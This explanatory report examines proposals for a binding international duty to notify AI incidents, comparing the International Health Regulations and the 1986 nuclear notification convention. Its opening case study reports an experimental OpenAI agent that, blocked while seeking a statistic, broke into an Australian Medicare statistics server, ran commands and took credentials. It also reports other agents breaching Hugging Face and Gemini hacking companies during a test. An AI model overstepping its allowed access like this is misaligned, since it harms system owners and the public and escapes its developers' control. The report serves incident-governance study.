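# Proposals for a binding international duty to notify AI incidents, modelled on the health and nuclear regimes

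## What is an international duty to notify AI incidents, and why do people want one?

An international duty to notify AI incidents would require a government that learns of a dangerous event involving an AI system to tell other governments, directly or through an international body. States already have similar duties for disease outbreaks, under the International Health Regulations, and for nuclear accidents, under a 1986 convention. Proposals for AI borrow from both. A breach of an Australian government website in 2026 illustrates what such a duty would have to deal with.

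### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, was training and testing an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that ran without the full safeguards of its public products. The model worked as an agent, able to browse, run commands and choose its own next steps. One of its tasks was to use published statistics to find out how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the Australian state of Victoria. The agent had trouble finding the answer and tried without success to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website run by the government agency Services Australia that covers spending under Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The agent found a way to make the website's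 server carry out its instructions without an account or password.

OpenAI later reported in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that the agent then ran commands, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files to the server. Gibson (2026) reproduced the statement at length in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*. In its review, OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached anyone's medical records. It also found activity on other Australian sites, including those of a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales and the health department in Victoria, where agents used an exposed access key.

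The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, dated the intrusion to 18 June when he disclosed it (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). Emails and text messages that a minister later tabled in parliament place it between 4 and 5 am on 19 June, Australian time, which was still 18 June in the United States. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), in the Australian Computer Society's magazine Information Age, has a timeline based on those documents. According to that timeline, OpenAI's security team had written up the intrusion by 12 August. The team had gone looking because other OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform, and the company was reviewing billions of earlier training and evaluation runs.

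OpenAI told Services Australia on 10 September, 29 days after that write-up, in an email sent to an inbox meant for security tip-offs from the public. The email arrived at 2.42 in the morning. Staff checked the inbox once a day and found it the following afternoon, about 35 hours later. They began verifying the claim on Monday 14 September. On the 15th they confirmed that the weakness was real, and the agency told the national cyber security centre. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nine days after the email. Albanese told the public on 24 September.

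The announcement came 97 days after the intrusion. OpenAI took up to 54 days to learn of it, and at least 29 more days passed before the Australian government knew. The government then knew for 14 days before the announcement.

Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that both the delay and the manner of the notice were unacceptable. He set up a taskforce to review the government's handling of such incidents and sought advice on whether anyone had committed an offence. OpenAI apologised on 28 September. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, explained the delay at a parliamentary committee hearing on 6 October, covered in Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and had since learned that it is better to inform people even with partial information.

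The documents support that lesson better than Kwon's explanation did, because they show that waiting did not make the first report accurate. After a month of fact-finding, OpenAI still told Services Australia in its 10 September email that it had no evidence of access to credentials. Eighteen days later, it listed credentials among the things the agent had retrieved.

On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review, without publishing the findings behind them. The third recommendation is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in a blog post, Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). That is weaker than the account in The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026), a Reuters story that presented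 mandatory reporting as settled. The government also plans a dedicated regulator, what Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) calls "significant penalties", and AI safety legislation in 2027. OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic told the committee that they would welcome mandatory reporting.

### Report, notification and public alert

People use "reporting" an AI incident to mean any of three acts, which have different senders and audiences. A law that ensures one of these acts may do nothing to ensure the others.

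An *incident report* is what a company tells a regulator or government about an incident, under domestic law or a voluntary scheme. OpenAI's email was a loose example. OpenAI sent it to the agency whose server the agent had entered, in the form an outside researcher might use to report a software flaw. Australia had no AI regulator to which the company could have written instead. OpenAI concedes that it sent the email late.

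A *notification* is what one state tells other states, or an international body, about an incident. There is no sign of one in the Medicare case. Albanese said that Australia had received no notification before 10 September. He mentioned no message from the United States, the government with the most direct authority over OpenAI, and no formal notice from Australia to third countries, whose own statistics portals may have had similar weaknesses. A day after the disclosure, he urged other countries to tackle AI collectively in a speech to the United Nations, as The Queenslander reported in *‘Only do it together’* (2026), but a speech of that kind doesn't give other governments the particulars of an incident. By early October, OpenAI had individually told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving its agents. Whether each country's government heard about it depended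 on whom OpenAI had chosen to write to and what the recipient did with the message.

A *public alert* is a warning about an incident that an authorised body issues to everyone. The closest thing to one here was Albanese's press conference, two weeks after the email. He mainly described what had happened and gave some reassurance to people worried about their records, but said little that would have helped the operator of another website fix the same vulnerability. Nobody had agreed beforehand who should speak first, and the tabled messages show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready.

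In *AI Goes Off Script*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, Fischer and Presta (2026) discuss Australia's experience alongside a similar case at Google, whose Gemini model hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test. Google told the public nearly two months later, and only when a newspaper asked for comment. They write that companies now decide how, when and what to report.

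### The working terms

Some further terms recur in every proposal, and the Medicare case helps to pin them down.

An *AI incident* is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system causes harm or a breach of security. The intrusion into the portal counts as a breach of security even though it exposed no patient's data. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't, either because it was stopped or by chance. The agent's failed attempt to access non-public data at the Institute of Health and Welfare comes close to being one, though it's debatable how serious the harm would have been. Near misses are easy to leave out of a reporting scheme because nobody has been hurt and often nobody outside the company knows about them.

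The *trigger* is the condition that makes a report or notification due. It must define both what kind of event counts and when the deadline starts to run. If a short deadline had run from when OpenAI first identified the intrusion, it would have expired in August. If it had run from when the company felt sure of its facts, it might not have started by the time of the email, because OpenAI's account of the credentials changed afterwards.

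A *contact point* is the office in each state that sends and receives notifications at any hour. Services Australia had a security operations centre that worked around the clock, but OpenAI's message went to an inbox that was checked once a day. A list of who to call, agreed in advance, would have saved a day and a half at almost no cost.

The *route* is the set of steps and decisions between a confidential report and a public alert. In Australia, the report went from the inbox to the agency's security team, then to the cyber security centre, the responsible minister, the prime minister and the press. Officials seem to have worked out much of this route as they went along. Albanese's taskforce had to determine whether existing processes suited AI-related cyber incidents, which suggests that he was unsure they did. States would have to settle the same questions for an international route: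 who receives the report, who checks it, who decides that other states should know, and who may warn the public if the state concerned does not want to.

### What makes a duty binding

A rule binds a state in international law when the state has accepted it in a form that creates a legal obligation. Usually this is a treaty that the state has ratified and that has entered into force, which happens once enough states have joined. Some treaties also let an international organisation adopt further rules that bind its members. Custom, a general practice that states follow because they regard it as law, can bind them without a written text. A state that breaks a binding rule is legally responsible to the states to which it owed the duty. They may demand that it comply and make good the damage, and they may take it to court if both sides have accepted that court's jurisdiction. No world police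 force enforces these rules, so states may still disobey them, but a state that stays silent despite a binding duty to notify has a breach of law to explain.

Governments sign a political declaration, by contrast, to state a shared aim, as 28 countries and the European Union did at Bletchley Park in 2023 on the risks of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. A government that ignores such a declaration may be embarrassed, but it has broken no law. Voluntary commitments by companies are even further from a duty between states. When OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, they promised one government certain controls and audits.

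Domestic laws on reporting AI incidents bind companies. The American and European rules that Fischer and Presta describe require developers to report certain incidents to an authority, but a company can comply fully without any other government learning of the incident. As of early December 2026, no treaty in force appears to impose an AI-specific duty on states to notify one another. Older treaties would cover some incidents because of their effects, such as an AI failure that released radiation across a border, but would not cover an AI agent breaking into a foreign ministry's server.

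A treaty duty would also depend on a domestic reporting law, because a government can pass on only what it knows. That law would in turn depend on companies looking for incidents in their own records. Kwon agreed with the committee that Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not sent its email. A treaty duty could have shortened the month after OpenAI noticed the breach, but not the weeks before, and only if American law had required OpenAI to report it and the treaty had required the US government to pass the report on.

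### The case for a duty, and the main worry

The most immediate reason for a duty to notify is to help contain incidents. An agent with internet access can enter systems in several countries during a single training run, and the people who could fix the vulnerability in one country may have no contact with the AI company in another. OpenAI's list of more than 100 affected organisations shows how widely an incident can spread. A state that is notified early can check its own systems, cut off access and preserve evidence while the logs still exist.

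A slower benefit is that others can learn from the incident. The Medicare agent met a series of blocks while looking for a statistic and kept trying ways around them, though nobody had instructed it to attack anyone. That information would be useful to anyone who runs a public data portal, and to a government deciding what safeguards to require during training. At present they learn it from news reports, if at all.

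The third reason is that governments might mistake an AI incident for the work of a foreign state. At the New York press conference, a journalist asked whether a foreign state was behind the intrusion. An AI agent had entered a government health server through a hidden weakness, copied internal files and left new ones behind, which to the victim looks much like spying. This confusion did no harm between Australia and the United States, but it might between rivals with armed forces on alert. A prompt message from the state where the developer is based could help prevent a wrong accusation. The argument is plausible, but the Medicare case cannot test it because Australian officials already had OpenAI's explanation when they began to investigate.

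One objection to a duty to notify is that a notification could expose secrets and weaknesses. OpenAI's email described how the server could be made to obey outside instructions, and until Services Australia had repaired it, anyone who obtained the email would have found it easier to repeat the attack. A notice sent to every government would give the same information to many more readers, some of them hostile. It might also disclose how a company trains its models, or how a state's intelligence agencies detect intrusions. Governments take this risk seriously even when they are the victims. Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken far too long to speak up, but he also said that national security matters would stay confidential, and his government did not release the findings of its own review.

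## How do the health and nuclear regimes turn a confidential report into a public alert?

Under the health rules, a government tells the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, about a dangerous outbreak in confidence. The head of the WHO can later warn the world, even if that government objects. Under the nuclear convention, a government notifies the states that an accident may affect, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) passes the notice on to the other states, and each state decides what to tell its own public. The convention gives no international body the job of issuing a public alert.

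### Whom the health rules bind

The International Health Regulations (IHR) bind every WHO member that does not reject them by a deadline, so states do not have to ratify them. WHO's overview, *International Health Regulations*, puts the number of countries at 196, and Palestine joined in December 2025. The present version, which dates from 2005, covers any event that can spread disease internationally. Governments wrote it after the 2003 SARS outbreak showed that the earlier rules were out of date.

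Every state must name a National IHR Focal Point, an office that the WHO can reach at any hour. The WHO must have contact offices that states can reach at any hour too. The WHO gives every state the contact details of all the other states' focal points, and each state must confirm its own details every year. OpenAI had no such list when it reported the Medicare breach.

### Which events a state must notify

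Countries use a flowchart in Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations to decide whether they must notify WHO of a health event. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) contains the current version. Officials first place an event detected by their country's health surveillance in one of three groups.

Four diseases go straight to notification: smallpox, polio from a wild-type virus, human influenza of a new subtype, and SARS. One case is enough. For a longer list, which includes cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever and haemorrhagic fevers such as Ebola, officials must always work through four questions. They must do the same for any other event of potential international concern, even if nobody knows the cause. The questions are:

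1. Is the impact on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

The state must notify if it answers yes to at least two of the questions. Otherwise it need not notify for now, but officials should return to the questions when they learn more.

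The fourth question in Annex 2, on the risk of travel and trade restrictions, is odd because the answer depends on how other governments will react. A government that fears travel bans and lost trade has a reason to keep an outbreak quiet, but under Annex 2 the risk of those restrictions counts towards a duty to report it.

The state answers the flowchart's questions itself, and words like "serious" and "significant" are vague enough to let a reluctant government answer no. The non-binding examples printed with the flowchart reduce this discretion a little. They list infections among health workers and evidence that a treatment has stopped working as signs of serious impact. An event can also be serious when it has made few people ill, or none. The regulations' definition of an event likewise includes any occurrence that creates a potential for disease. A laboratory leak that infected nobody,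 the health equivalent of a near miss, could therefore be notifiable.

Article 6 gives the state 24 hours to notify the WHO after officials have assessed the event, and that assessment may come well after a doctor first saw a patient. Annex 1 requires each state to be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours, so a report could take 72 hours to get from a health ministry to the WHO without anyone breaking a rule. Local and regional offices must also pass urgent reports upwards "immediately", but the rules set them no limit in hours.

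The first notice need not be complete, but the state must then keep sending what it learns, such as laboratory results, numbers of cases and deaths, and the measures it has taken. A duty modelled on Article 6 would call for an early notice and later corrections, so it would largely rule out OpenAI's excuse that it wanted more facts first.

Article 8 covers events that officials don't yet know enough about to answer the four questions. The state should still keep the WHO informed, and it may ask for help in assessing the evidence. Article 7 extends the duty to unusual events of any origin, which would include an outbreak that someone started on purpose, with or without the help of AI.

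### When the WHO hears from someone else

The WHO doesn't have to wait for the government concerned to report, because Article 9 allows it to use reports from other sources. Its staff look for these reports. At the WHO's office for the Western Pacific, epidemic intelligence officers check news media and online warning systems such as ProMED twice a day, every day.

The WHO also learns of health risks from other governments. According to training slides from PAHO (2023), the WHO's regional office for the Americas, a state that finds evidence of a health risk outside its own territory must tell the WHO within 24 hours. The evidence could be an infected traveller, a disease-carrying insect or a contaminated shipment. The treaty itself requires this notice only "as far as practicable".

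Before the WHO acts on an unofficial report, it must ask about the report with the government of the country where the event is supposedly happening. Article 10 gives that government 24 hours to reply, or at least acknowledge the request, and to supply whatever information it has. The WHO must also offer to help assess the risk, and this help can include sending experts.

The government can refuse the experts, and the WHO has no right to inspect a hospital or laboratory uninvited, so verification under the IHR consists mostly of asking the government. If the government refuses and the risk is large enough, the WHO should share what it knows with other states, "taking into account the views" of the government concerned. This is a mild sanction, because a state that refuses to cooperate loses some control over what its neighbours hear.

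### The closed site and the public site

Article 11 decides who else may learn what a state has told the WHO. The general rule is that the WHO sends all states, in confidence, the information they need to respond to a health risk. The exception is for what states have volunteered: their notifications, their consultations about doubtful cases and their reports about risks abroad. The WHO may use that information to verify and assess the event and to help, but it may not make it generally available to other states until one of four conditions holds, unless the state agrees:

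- the head of the WHO has declared an international emergency;
- the WHO has confirmed that the disease has spread across borders;
- there is evidence that control measures are unlikely to work, or that the state lacks the capacity to carry them out;
- the movement of travellers or goods calls for international control measures at once.

The WHO must consult the state before it shares the information. It does not need the state's consent.

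The exception does not list what the WHO picks up from the news, or what a government replies when the WHO asks it to verify a rumour. Read literally, this gives a state that notifies early a period of protection, whereas the WHO may be able to tell other governments straight away if a state waits to be asked. Ministers may not know or care about this difference during an outbreak.

Governments receive the confidential information through the Event Information Site. According to *Global public health intelligence*, a paper on how the WHO works in practice, only national focal points, authorised WHO staff and selected intergovernmental organisations can log in. The site has run since 2007, when the 2005 regulations came into force. Each posting describes the event, covers the four Annex 2 questions, and gives the WHO's risk assessment and its advice to governments.

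The WHO alerts the public through a separate publication, the Disease Outbreak News, which it has put online since 1996. *Reporting trends and seasonality in the World Health Organization's Disease Outbreak News*, which covers reports from 1996 to 2023, puts the page's readership at about 2.6 million visits a year. WHO's *Disease Outbreak News (DONs)* gives Article 11.4 of the International Health Regulations as the legal basis. That paragraph lets the WHO publish information that a state gave it in confidence if other information about the event is already public and people need an authoritative and independent account. The WHO must also have made the information available to governments.

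When the WHO learns of an event through a notification, it can confirm or correct information that is already public. On a strict reading, it can't be the first to make the event public unless it declares an emergency. A report of an outbreak that no journalist or local official has mentioned therefore stays confidential among governments.

The WHO doesn't have to publish even when it is allowed to. Its stated criteria for publishing cover events of unknown cause that could affect travel or trade, known diseases with a proven ability to spread internationally, and events of high public concern. It also says that its list of published events is not exhaustive. An outsider who sees no outbreak news about a country cannot tell whether nothing serious has happened, the information is still confidential, or the WHO has chosen to wait. *The WHO Disease Outbreak News during the Covid-19 pandemic*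 notes that a decision to use or avoid a particular channel can prompt speculation about political pressure on the WHO.

### The emergency declaration

The strongest alert is a public health emergency of international concern. Article 1 defines this as an extraordinary event that endangers other states through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated response. Under Article 12, the WHO's Director-General decides whether an event qualifies. The Director-General must consider the state's information, the Annex 2 questions, the scientific evidence, the advice of an Emergency Committee, and the risk that the event will harm health, spread or disrupt international traffic.

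The Director-General first consults the state where the event is happening. If they agree that it is an emergency, a committee of outside experts advises on what to recommend. If they still disagree after 48 hours, the Director-General asks the committee whether the event is an emergency. The Director-General chooses the committee's members, who should include at least one expert nominated by the state. The state may argue its case at the meeting but may not ask for a postponement. The committee then gives its views, and the Director-General decides.

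If the Director-General of the World Health Organization declares a public health emergency of international concern, they must tell all states and then the public, and issue temporary recommendations on matters such as travel and trade. The recommendations are not binding and expire after three months unless the Director-General extends them.

The International Health Regulations (IHR) require a public alert about a particular event only when it is declared an emergency. For lesser events, an alert depends on the WHO's discretion and on what is already public. While negotiating amendments to the regulations, governments considered and rejected an "early action alert" for events that fall short of an emergency but still call for WHO recommendations.

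### What changed in 2024

The World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO member states, adopted amendments to the rules on 1 June 2024, after COVID-19 had led governments to look for weaknesses in them. WHO notified states of the amendments on 19 September 2024. Most states had until 19 July 2025 to reject them, and the amendments came into force on 19 September 2025 for those that did not.

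The amendments left the main steps as they were. The deadline is still 24 hours, two yes answers still make an event notifiable, and the same conditions still govern what the WHO may share. The changes that bear on the route are these:

- The Director-General can now declare a "pandemic emergency", a higher level of alert for a communicable disease that is spreading widely, or at high risk of it, and that meets further tests of disruption and strain on health systems.
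- Where the WHO "may" have shared information about a state that refused its help, it now "should" if the risk is large enough.
- Where a state "may" have consulted the WHO about a doubtful event, it now "should".
- Annex 2 now names clusters of severe respiratory disease of unknown or novel cause among the events that officials must run through the four questions.

A new committee of all the parties oversees implementation, but its role is only to facilitate and advise, and the text describes it as "non-punitive". The United States and the European Union had wanted a firmer arrangement.

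Eleven states rejected the amendments: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, the Philippines and the United States. Seven explained that their parliaments had to approve the amendments first, and they are due to withdraw their rejections once that happens. The other four, Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States, seem to have had political reasons, chiefly a fear that the WHO would interfere with national decisions. Iran, New Zealand and Slovakia were on a slower timetable because they had rejected an earlier amendment that shortened the deadlines. The WHO therefore counted 182 states under the new text when it came into force.

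A state that rejects an amendment is still bound by the older text, including its duty to notify. Still, the episode is a caution for anyone who hopes to use the same opt-out procedure for AI. The procedure brought in most of the world within 16 months of adoption, but the United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, was among the countries that opted out.

### An invented outbreak, hour by hour

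Suppose an unknown respiratory disease appears in a port city in Arden, a country neighbouring Belmar, and everyone follows the rules.

| Hour | What happens | Rule | Who knows by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A hospital reports five patients with severe pneumonia, two of them nurses. Tests for known causes are negative. | Annex 1 | Local health officials |
| 12 | The report reaches Arden's health ministry, which should be able to assess it within 48 hours. | Annex 1 | Arden's government |
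| 50 | The ministry finds the impact serious, because staff are infected, and the event unusual. That makes two yes answers, and the 24-hour deadline starts. | Annex 2 | Arden's government |
| 70 | Arden's focal point notifies the WHO. | Article 6 | The WHO |
| 76 | The WHO judges that none of the four conditions for telling all other states holds yet. Arden does not agree to early sharing. | Article 11.2 | The WHO |
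| 100 | Belmar finds the disease in a traveller from Arden and tells the WHO. | Article 9.2 | The WHO and Belmar |
| 110 | The WHO confirms international spread and consults Arden, which objects. The WHO posts the event on the closed site. | Article 11.2 and 11.3 | All governments |
| 118 | A newspaper in Belmar reports the traveller's illness. | None | Its readers |
| 124 | The WHO publishes an item in the Disease Outbreak News. | Article 11.4 | The public |
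| 130 | The Director-General thinks the event is an emergency and consults Arden, which disagrees. | Article 12.2 | The public |
| 178 | After 48 hours without agreement, the Director-General calls the Emergency Committee. | Article 12.3 | The public |
| 190 | The committee has met and heard Arden. The Director-General declares an emergency and issues recommendations, to governments first and then to everyone. | Articles 12 and 49 | The public |

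Other governments hear 40 hours after the WHO does. The public hears 14 hours later, and only because of the newspaper. Without the newspaper, the WHO would have no clear basis for publishing until the declaration, almost eight days after the hospital's report.

Now suppose Arden decides not to notify. At hour 30 a warning system picks up a nurse's message on a local forum, and at hour 34 the WHO asks Arden about it. Arden has until hour 58 to answer. If it replies that this is ordinary seasonal pneumonia and declines any help, the WHO has to decide whether an anonymous message justifies warning other states despite the government's denial. The text permits and even encourages the warning, but the WHO still has to find the evidence. Belmar's infected traveller therefore matters far more than in the first version, because the WHO can confirm that case without Arden.

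### The nuclear convention

Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster. It entered into force a month later because it needed the consent of only three states. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* lists 136 parties, four of them international organisations. The list includes the United States, Russia, China, France, Britain, India, Pakistan and Israel, but not North Korea.

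The Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) reproduces the treaty in seven pages, and only five of the treaty's 17 articles cover the route from confidential report to public alert.

Article 1 covers accidents that release radioactive material, or are likely to, if the release has crossed or could cross a border in a way that could matter for safety in another state. The accident must also involve a listed facility or activity, such as any nuclear reactor "wherever located", a fuel plant, a waste site, the transport of nuclear fuel, or a radioactive power source in a space object.

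A state's duty to notify covers accidents at its own facilities and at those run by companies under its jurisdiction or control. This would suit AI, where private companies build most of the leading systems. The threshold would suit AI less well, because it excludes severe accidents whose effects stay inside one country and failures that operators catch before any release becomes likely. The convention also sets no numerical limit, and the state where the accident happens judges whether the release could matter to its neighbours.

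The list in Article 1 leaves out nuclear weapons. An accident with a warhead comes under Article 3, under which states "may notify" other nuclear accidents. States with nuclear arsenals could therefore accept a binding duty for their power stations without accepting one for their bombs. Governments would probably ask for the same exemption for military AI.

When an accident meets the test, Article 2 requires the state to notify the IAEA and the states that the accident has affected or may affect "forthwith", either directly or through the agency. It sets no deadline in hours. This first notice gives the nature of the accident, the time and, where appropriate, the exact location. Under Article 5, the state must then promptly send any details it has on the cause, the quantity and make-up of the release, the weather, protective measures and how the release will probably develop. It must update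 these details at suitable intervals.

Article 4 requires the IAEA to pass the first notice immediately to all parties, all its own member states, any other states that may be affected, and the relevant international organisations. The agency must also give the details to any party, member state or relevant organisation that asks for them. It has no discretion to withhold the first notice, and it does not have to find that the accident has reached a certain level of severity before passing the notice on.

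Only Article 5.3 of the convention provides for confidentiality. It lets recipients use the follow-up details without restriction, except those that the notifying state provided in confidence. This exception does not cover the first notice. A state can therefore ask other governments to keep the cause of an accident or the design of a reactor confidential, but the convention does not let it impose the same secrecy on the accident itself.

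The convention has no counterpart to the later steps of the health route. It does not provide for the IAEA to act on press reports or another country's radiation readings, or to demand an explanation from a government that has not notified. The IAEA therefore has nothing to pass on if the responsible government does not notify. An affected state can ask for more information only after a notification, and Article 6 then requires the notifying state to respond promptly, as far as is reasonably practicable. No article mentions a warning to the public.

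### The IAEA's portal and the severity scale

Notices travel through a website, the Unified System for Information Exchange in Incidents and Emergencies (USIE). The IAEA launched it in June 2011, during the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear emergency in Japan, replacing two older systems, as World Nuclear News' *New IAEA system to streamline communications* reported. The agency calls it the primary channel for governments to share information about nuclear and radiological emergencies, including those with a security cause. Only officials designated by states or international organisations can log in. IAEA's *USIE 20 Years of 24/7 Secure Nuclear and Radiological Emergency Communication* reports more than 1,400 users from over 150 member states and 19 international organisations.

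USIE resembles the WHO's closed site, but the nuclear system has no equivalent of an emergency declaration. Instead, the public usually hears an event's rating on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which runs from 1 to 7. Levels 1 to 3 are "incidents" and levels 4 to 7 are "accidents".

Assessors rate an event on its effects on people and the environment, the state of the barriers that contain radiation inside the facility, and the loss of safety provisions. The worst of the three results becomes the rating. Because a loss of safety provisions counts even when no radiation has escaped, assessors can rate a near miss, which the convention's own trigger may exclude. According to Energy Encyclopedia's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)*, the authorities of the country where the event happened assign the rating, and they can issue a provisional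 figure and revise it later.

A rating helps people compare events, but it does not trigger the duty to notify. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale* explains that US plant operators don't have to classify events on the scale or use it when they notify authorities outside the plant. The commission has separately committed to sending the IAEA a rating for events that meet agreed criteria. A similar scale for AI incidents could help the public understand how bad an event was, but separate rules would still have to specify who must notify whom.

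### Seven questions for judging any route

Both regimes have to make the same series of decisions, and they often decide differently. Any proposal on AI incidents can be tested by asking how it would handle each decision.

| Question | International Health Regulations | Early Notification Convention |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What triggers a notification, and who owes it? | One of four diseases, or two yes answers out of four. The state where the event happens owes it. | A release that may cross a border and matter for safety there. The state with jurisdiction over the facility or activity owes it. |
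| 2. To whom, and how fast? | The WHO, within 24 hours of assessment. | States that may be affected and the IAEA, "forthwith". |
| 3. May the recipient use other sources? | Yes, including the press and other governments, but it must first ask the state concerned. | No provision. |
| 4. Who verifies? | The state, at the WHO's request. The WHO can offer experts but can't impose them. | Nobody. |
| 5. Which states hear in confidence? | All of them, once one of four conditions holds or the state agrees. | All receive the first notice, which the confidentiality clause does not cover. The state may mark details as confidential. |
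| 6. Who decides to warn the public, and on what criteria? | The Director-General must do so for an emergency that meets the definition. The WHO may do so for lesser events that are already public. | Each government, for its own public. The convention has no criteria. |
| 7. Can the notifying state block the warning? | No. It can argue against an emergency declaration and delay it by at least 48 hours. | There is no international warning to block. |

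The two regimes place the duty to notify on different states, and the difference matters for AI. An outbreak normally starts and does its first damage in the same country, so the IHR can place the duty on the government of that territory. The Medicare breach happened on a server in Australia, but the model belonged to OpenAI, an American company. A rule copied from Article 6 of the IHR would have made Australia responsible for notifying a breach that it didn't know about for almost three months, while one copied from the nuclear convention would have put the duty on the United States, as the state with jurisdiction over OpenAI.

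The third and fourth questions matter more for AI than for radiation. Other countries' instruments will detect fallout that crosses a border, but an intrusion by an AI agent may leave few traces that its victim can find, and the developer may hold the only full record. If the recipient of a report is not allowed to use other sources, such as a warning from the laboratory that tested the model or from another company the agent attacked, it would depend entirely on the developer and its government.

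The health and nuclear answers to the sixth question don't carry over neatly to AI either. A warning about a flaw in a server can help the next attacker, a problem that neither older regime had to solve. A warning about an infection, for example, does not make the virus more dangerous. The criteria for an AI alert would therefore need to take account of whether the people responsible have fixed the flaw, and set a deadline after which the warning goes out regardless.

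A proposal answers one of the seven questions only if it names who acts and under what condition. "States should share information about serious incidents" does neither. A text that answers only the first two questions can create a duty to notify, but the notice may go no further than its recipient. The answers to the fifth, sixth and seventh questions determine whether the information reaches other governments and the public.

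## Did states notify when they had reasons to stay silent?

States often notified late or not at all. In the best-known cases under both regimes, outsiders saw signs of the event before the responsible government told them anything, and sometimes that government never admitted it. But governments were the first to make most recorded outbreaks public. Together, the two records give a fair idea of when a government will stay silent or delay.

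### SARS and the old health rules

When SARS appeared, the health rules required states to notify only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so China broke no duty to notify when it kept quiet about an unusual pneumonia in its south. According to *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags*, the Chinese health ministry reported 300 cases and five deaths to the WHO on 11 February 2003, and later acknowledged that the outbreak went back to 16 November 2002, 87 days before that report.

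The WHO had its first hint within two weeks, on 27 November, when a Canadian system for scanning online news picked up a possible influenza outbreak in southern China (Ge 2025, *Empowered by Information*). The WHO asked China about it, and China dismissed the request. It asked again on 10 February, after Hong Kong media had reported an epidemic, and this time China confirmed the outbreak but said it was under control. The old rules did not let the WHO alert its members without the affected state's consent. The WHO issued a global alert anyway on 12 March, but by then hospital staff in Hong Kong, Singapore and Hanoi had fallen ill.

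Governments had agreed in 1995 to revise the rules but made slow progress. SARS gave the work new urgency, as *Prospects for Emerging Infections in East and Southeast Asia* notes, and the 2005 text legalized much of what the WHO had just done without permission. *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations*, written soon afterwards, argues that a state has less reason to hide an outbreak if the WHO can learn of it from other sources.

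### COVID-19, from the leaked notices to the declaration

On 30 December 2019 Wuhan's health commission sent the city's hospitals two urgent notices about pneumonia of unknown origin. The notices leaked online the same day, according to the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China* (2020). The WHO knew of the outbreak by the next day. WHO member states later requested an inquiry, and its report, the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *COVID-19* (2021), identifies three ways the news reached the WHO, none of which was a notification from the Chinese government.

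In its April 2020 timeline, the WHO wrote, loosely, that the Wuhan commission had "reported" the cluster (WHO, 2020). In the June version that replaced it, the WHO explained that its own staff in China had found a statement on the commission's website (WHO, 2020).

| Date | What the WHO learned | From whom |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December | Wuhan has a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases. | The commission's website, a translated news report on ProMED, and an email from Taiwan's disease control agency |
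| 3 January | There are 44 cases, with some details. | Chinese officials, after WHO requests on 1 and 2 January |
| 9 January | The cause is a new coronavirus. | Chinese authorities |
| 11 January | The virus's genetic sequence. | China |
| 13 January | A traveller from Wuhan has the disease in Thailand. | Thailand's health ministry |
| 15 January | A second traveller has it in Japan. | Japan's health ministry |
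| 20–21 January | People are infecting one another, and health workers are among the sick. | Chinese experts on television, and the WHO's first mission to Wuhan |

The WHO posted the event on its closed site for governments on 5 January and published its first outbreak news the same day.

China may have missed a deadline, but this is less clear than the later quarrel suggests. Chinese officials briefed the WHO on 3 January, the same day that the Panel gives for the formal request for verification. China probably also had a duty to notify without being asked, since 27 cases of pneumonia with no known cause look both serious and unusual. The rules allow 72 hours in total for this. Counted from the Wuhan notices, that time would have run out on about 2 January, just before the briefing.

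The later delays look worse. The Wuhan Institute of Virology had almost the entire genome by 2 January, but no sequence became public until 11 January. *Scared to Share* (Carnegie and Carson, 2023) reports that the Chinese laboratory that published it was shut down the next day. On 14 January the WHO was still repeating the Chinese finding of "no clear evidence" that people were infecting one another, although it said at a press briefing that day that limited transmission was possible.

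The WHO also delayed. Its Emergency Committee met on 22 and 23 January and split evenly, partly because members could recommend only a full emergency or nothing. The Director-General declared the emergency on 30 January, when there were 98 cases in 18 countries outside China. The Panel thinks the outbreak probably met the criteria by the first meeting. Most governments did little for another month after the declaration, so an earlier alert would have helped only those prepared to act on it.

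The Panel's remedy was to let the WHO publish information about outbreaks without a government's prior approval. The Brussels Times' *How to reinforce WHO and make COVID-19 the last pandemic* quotes the Panel's recommendation that the World Health Assembly give the WHO "explicit authority to publish information about outbreaks with pandemic potential immediately". Helen Clark, the Panel's co-chair, said that sensitivities about sovereignty should not delay an alert. PBS's *International panel calls for overhaul of pandemic preparedness efforts* expressed doubt that countries would agree. They did not, and the 2024 amendments left the conditions for publishing unchanged.

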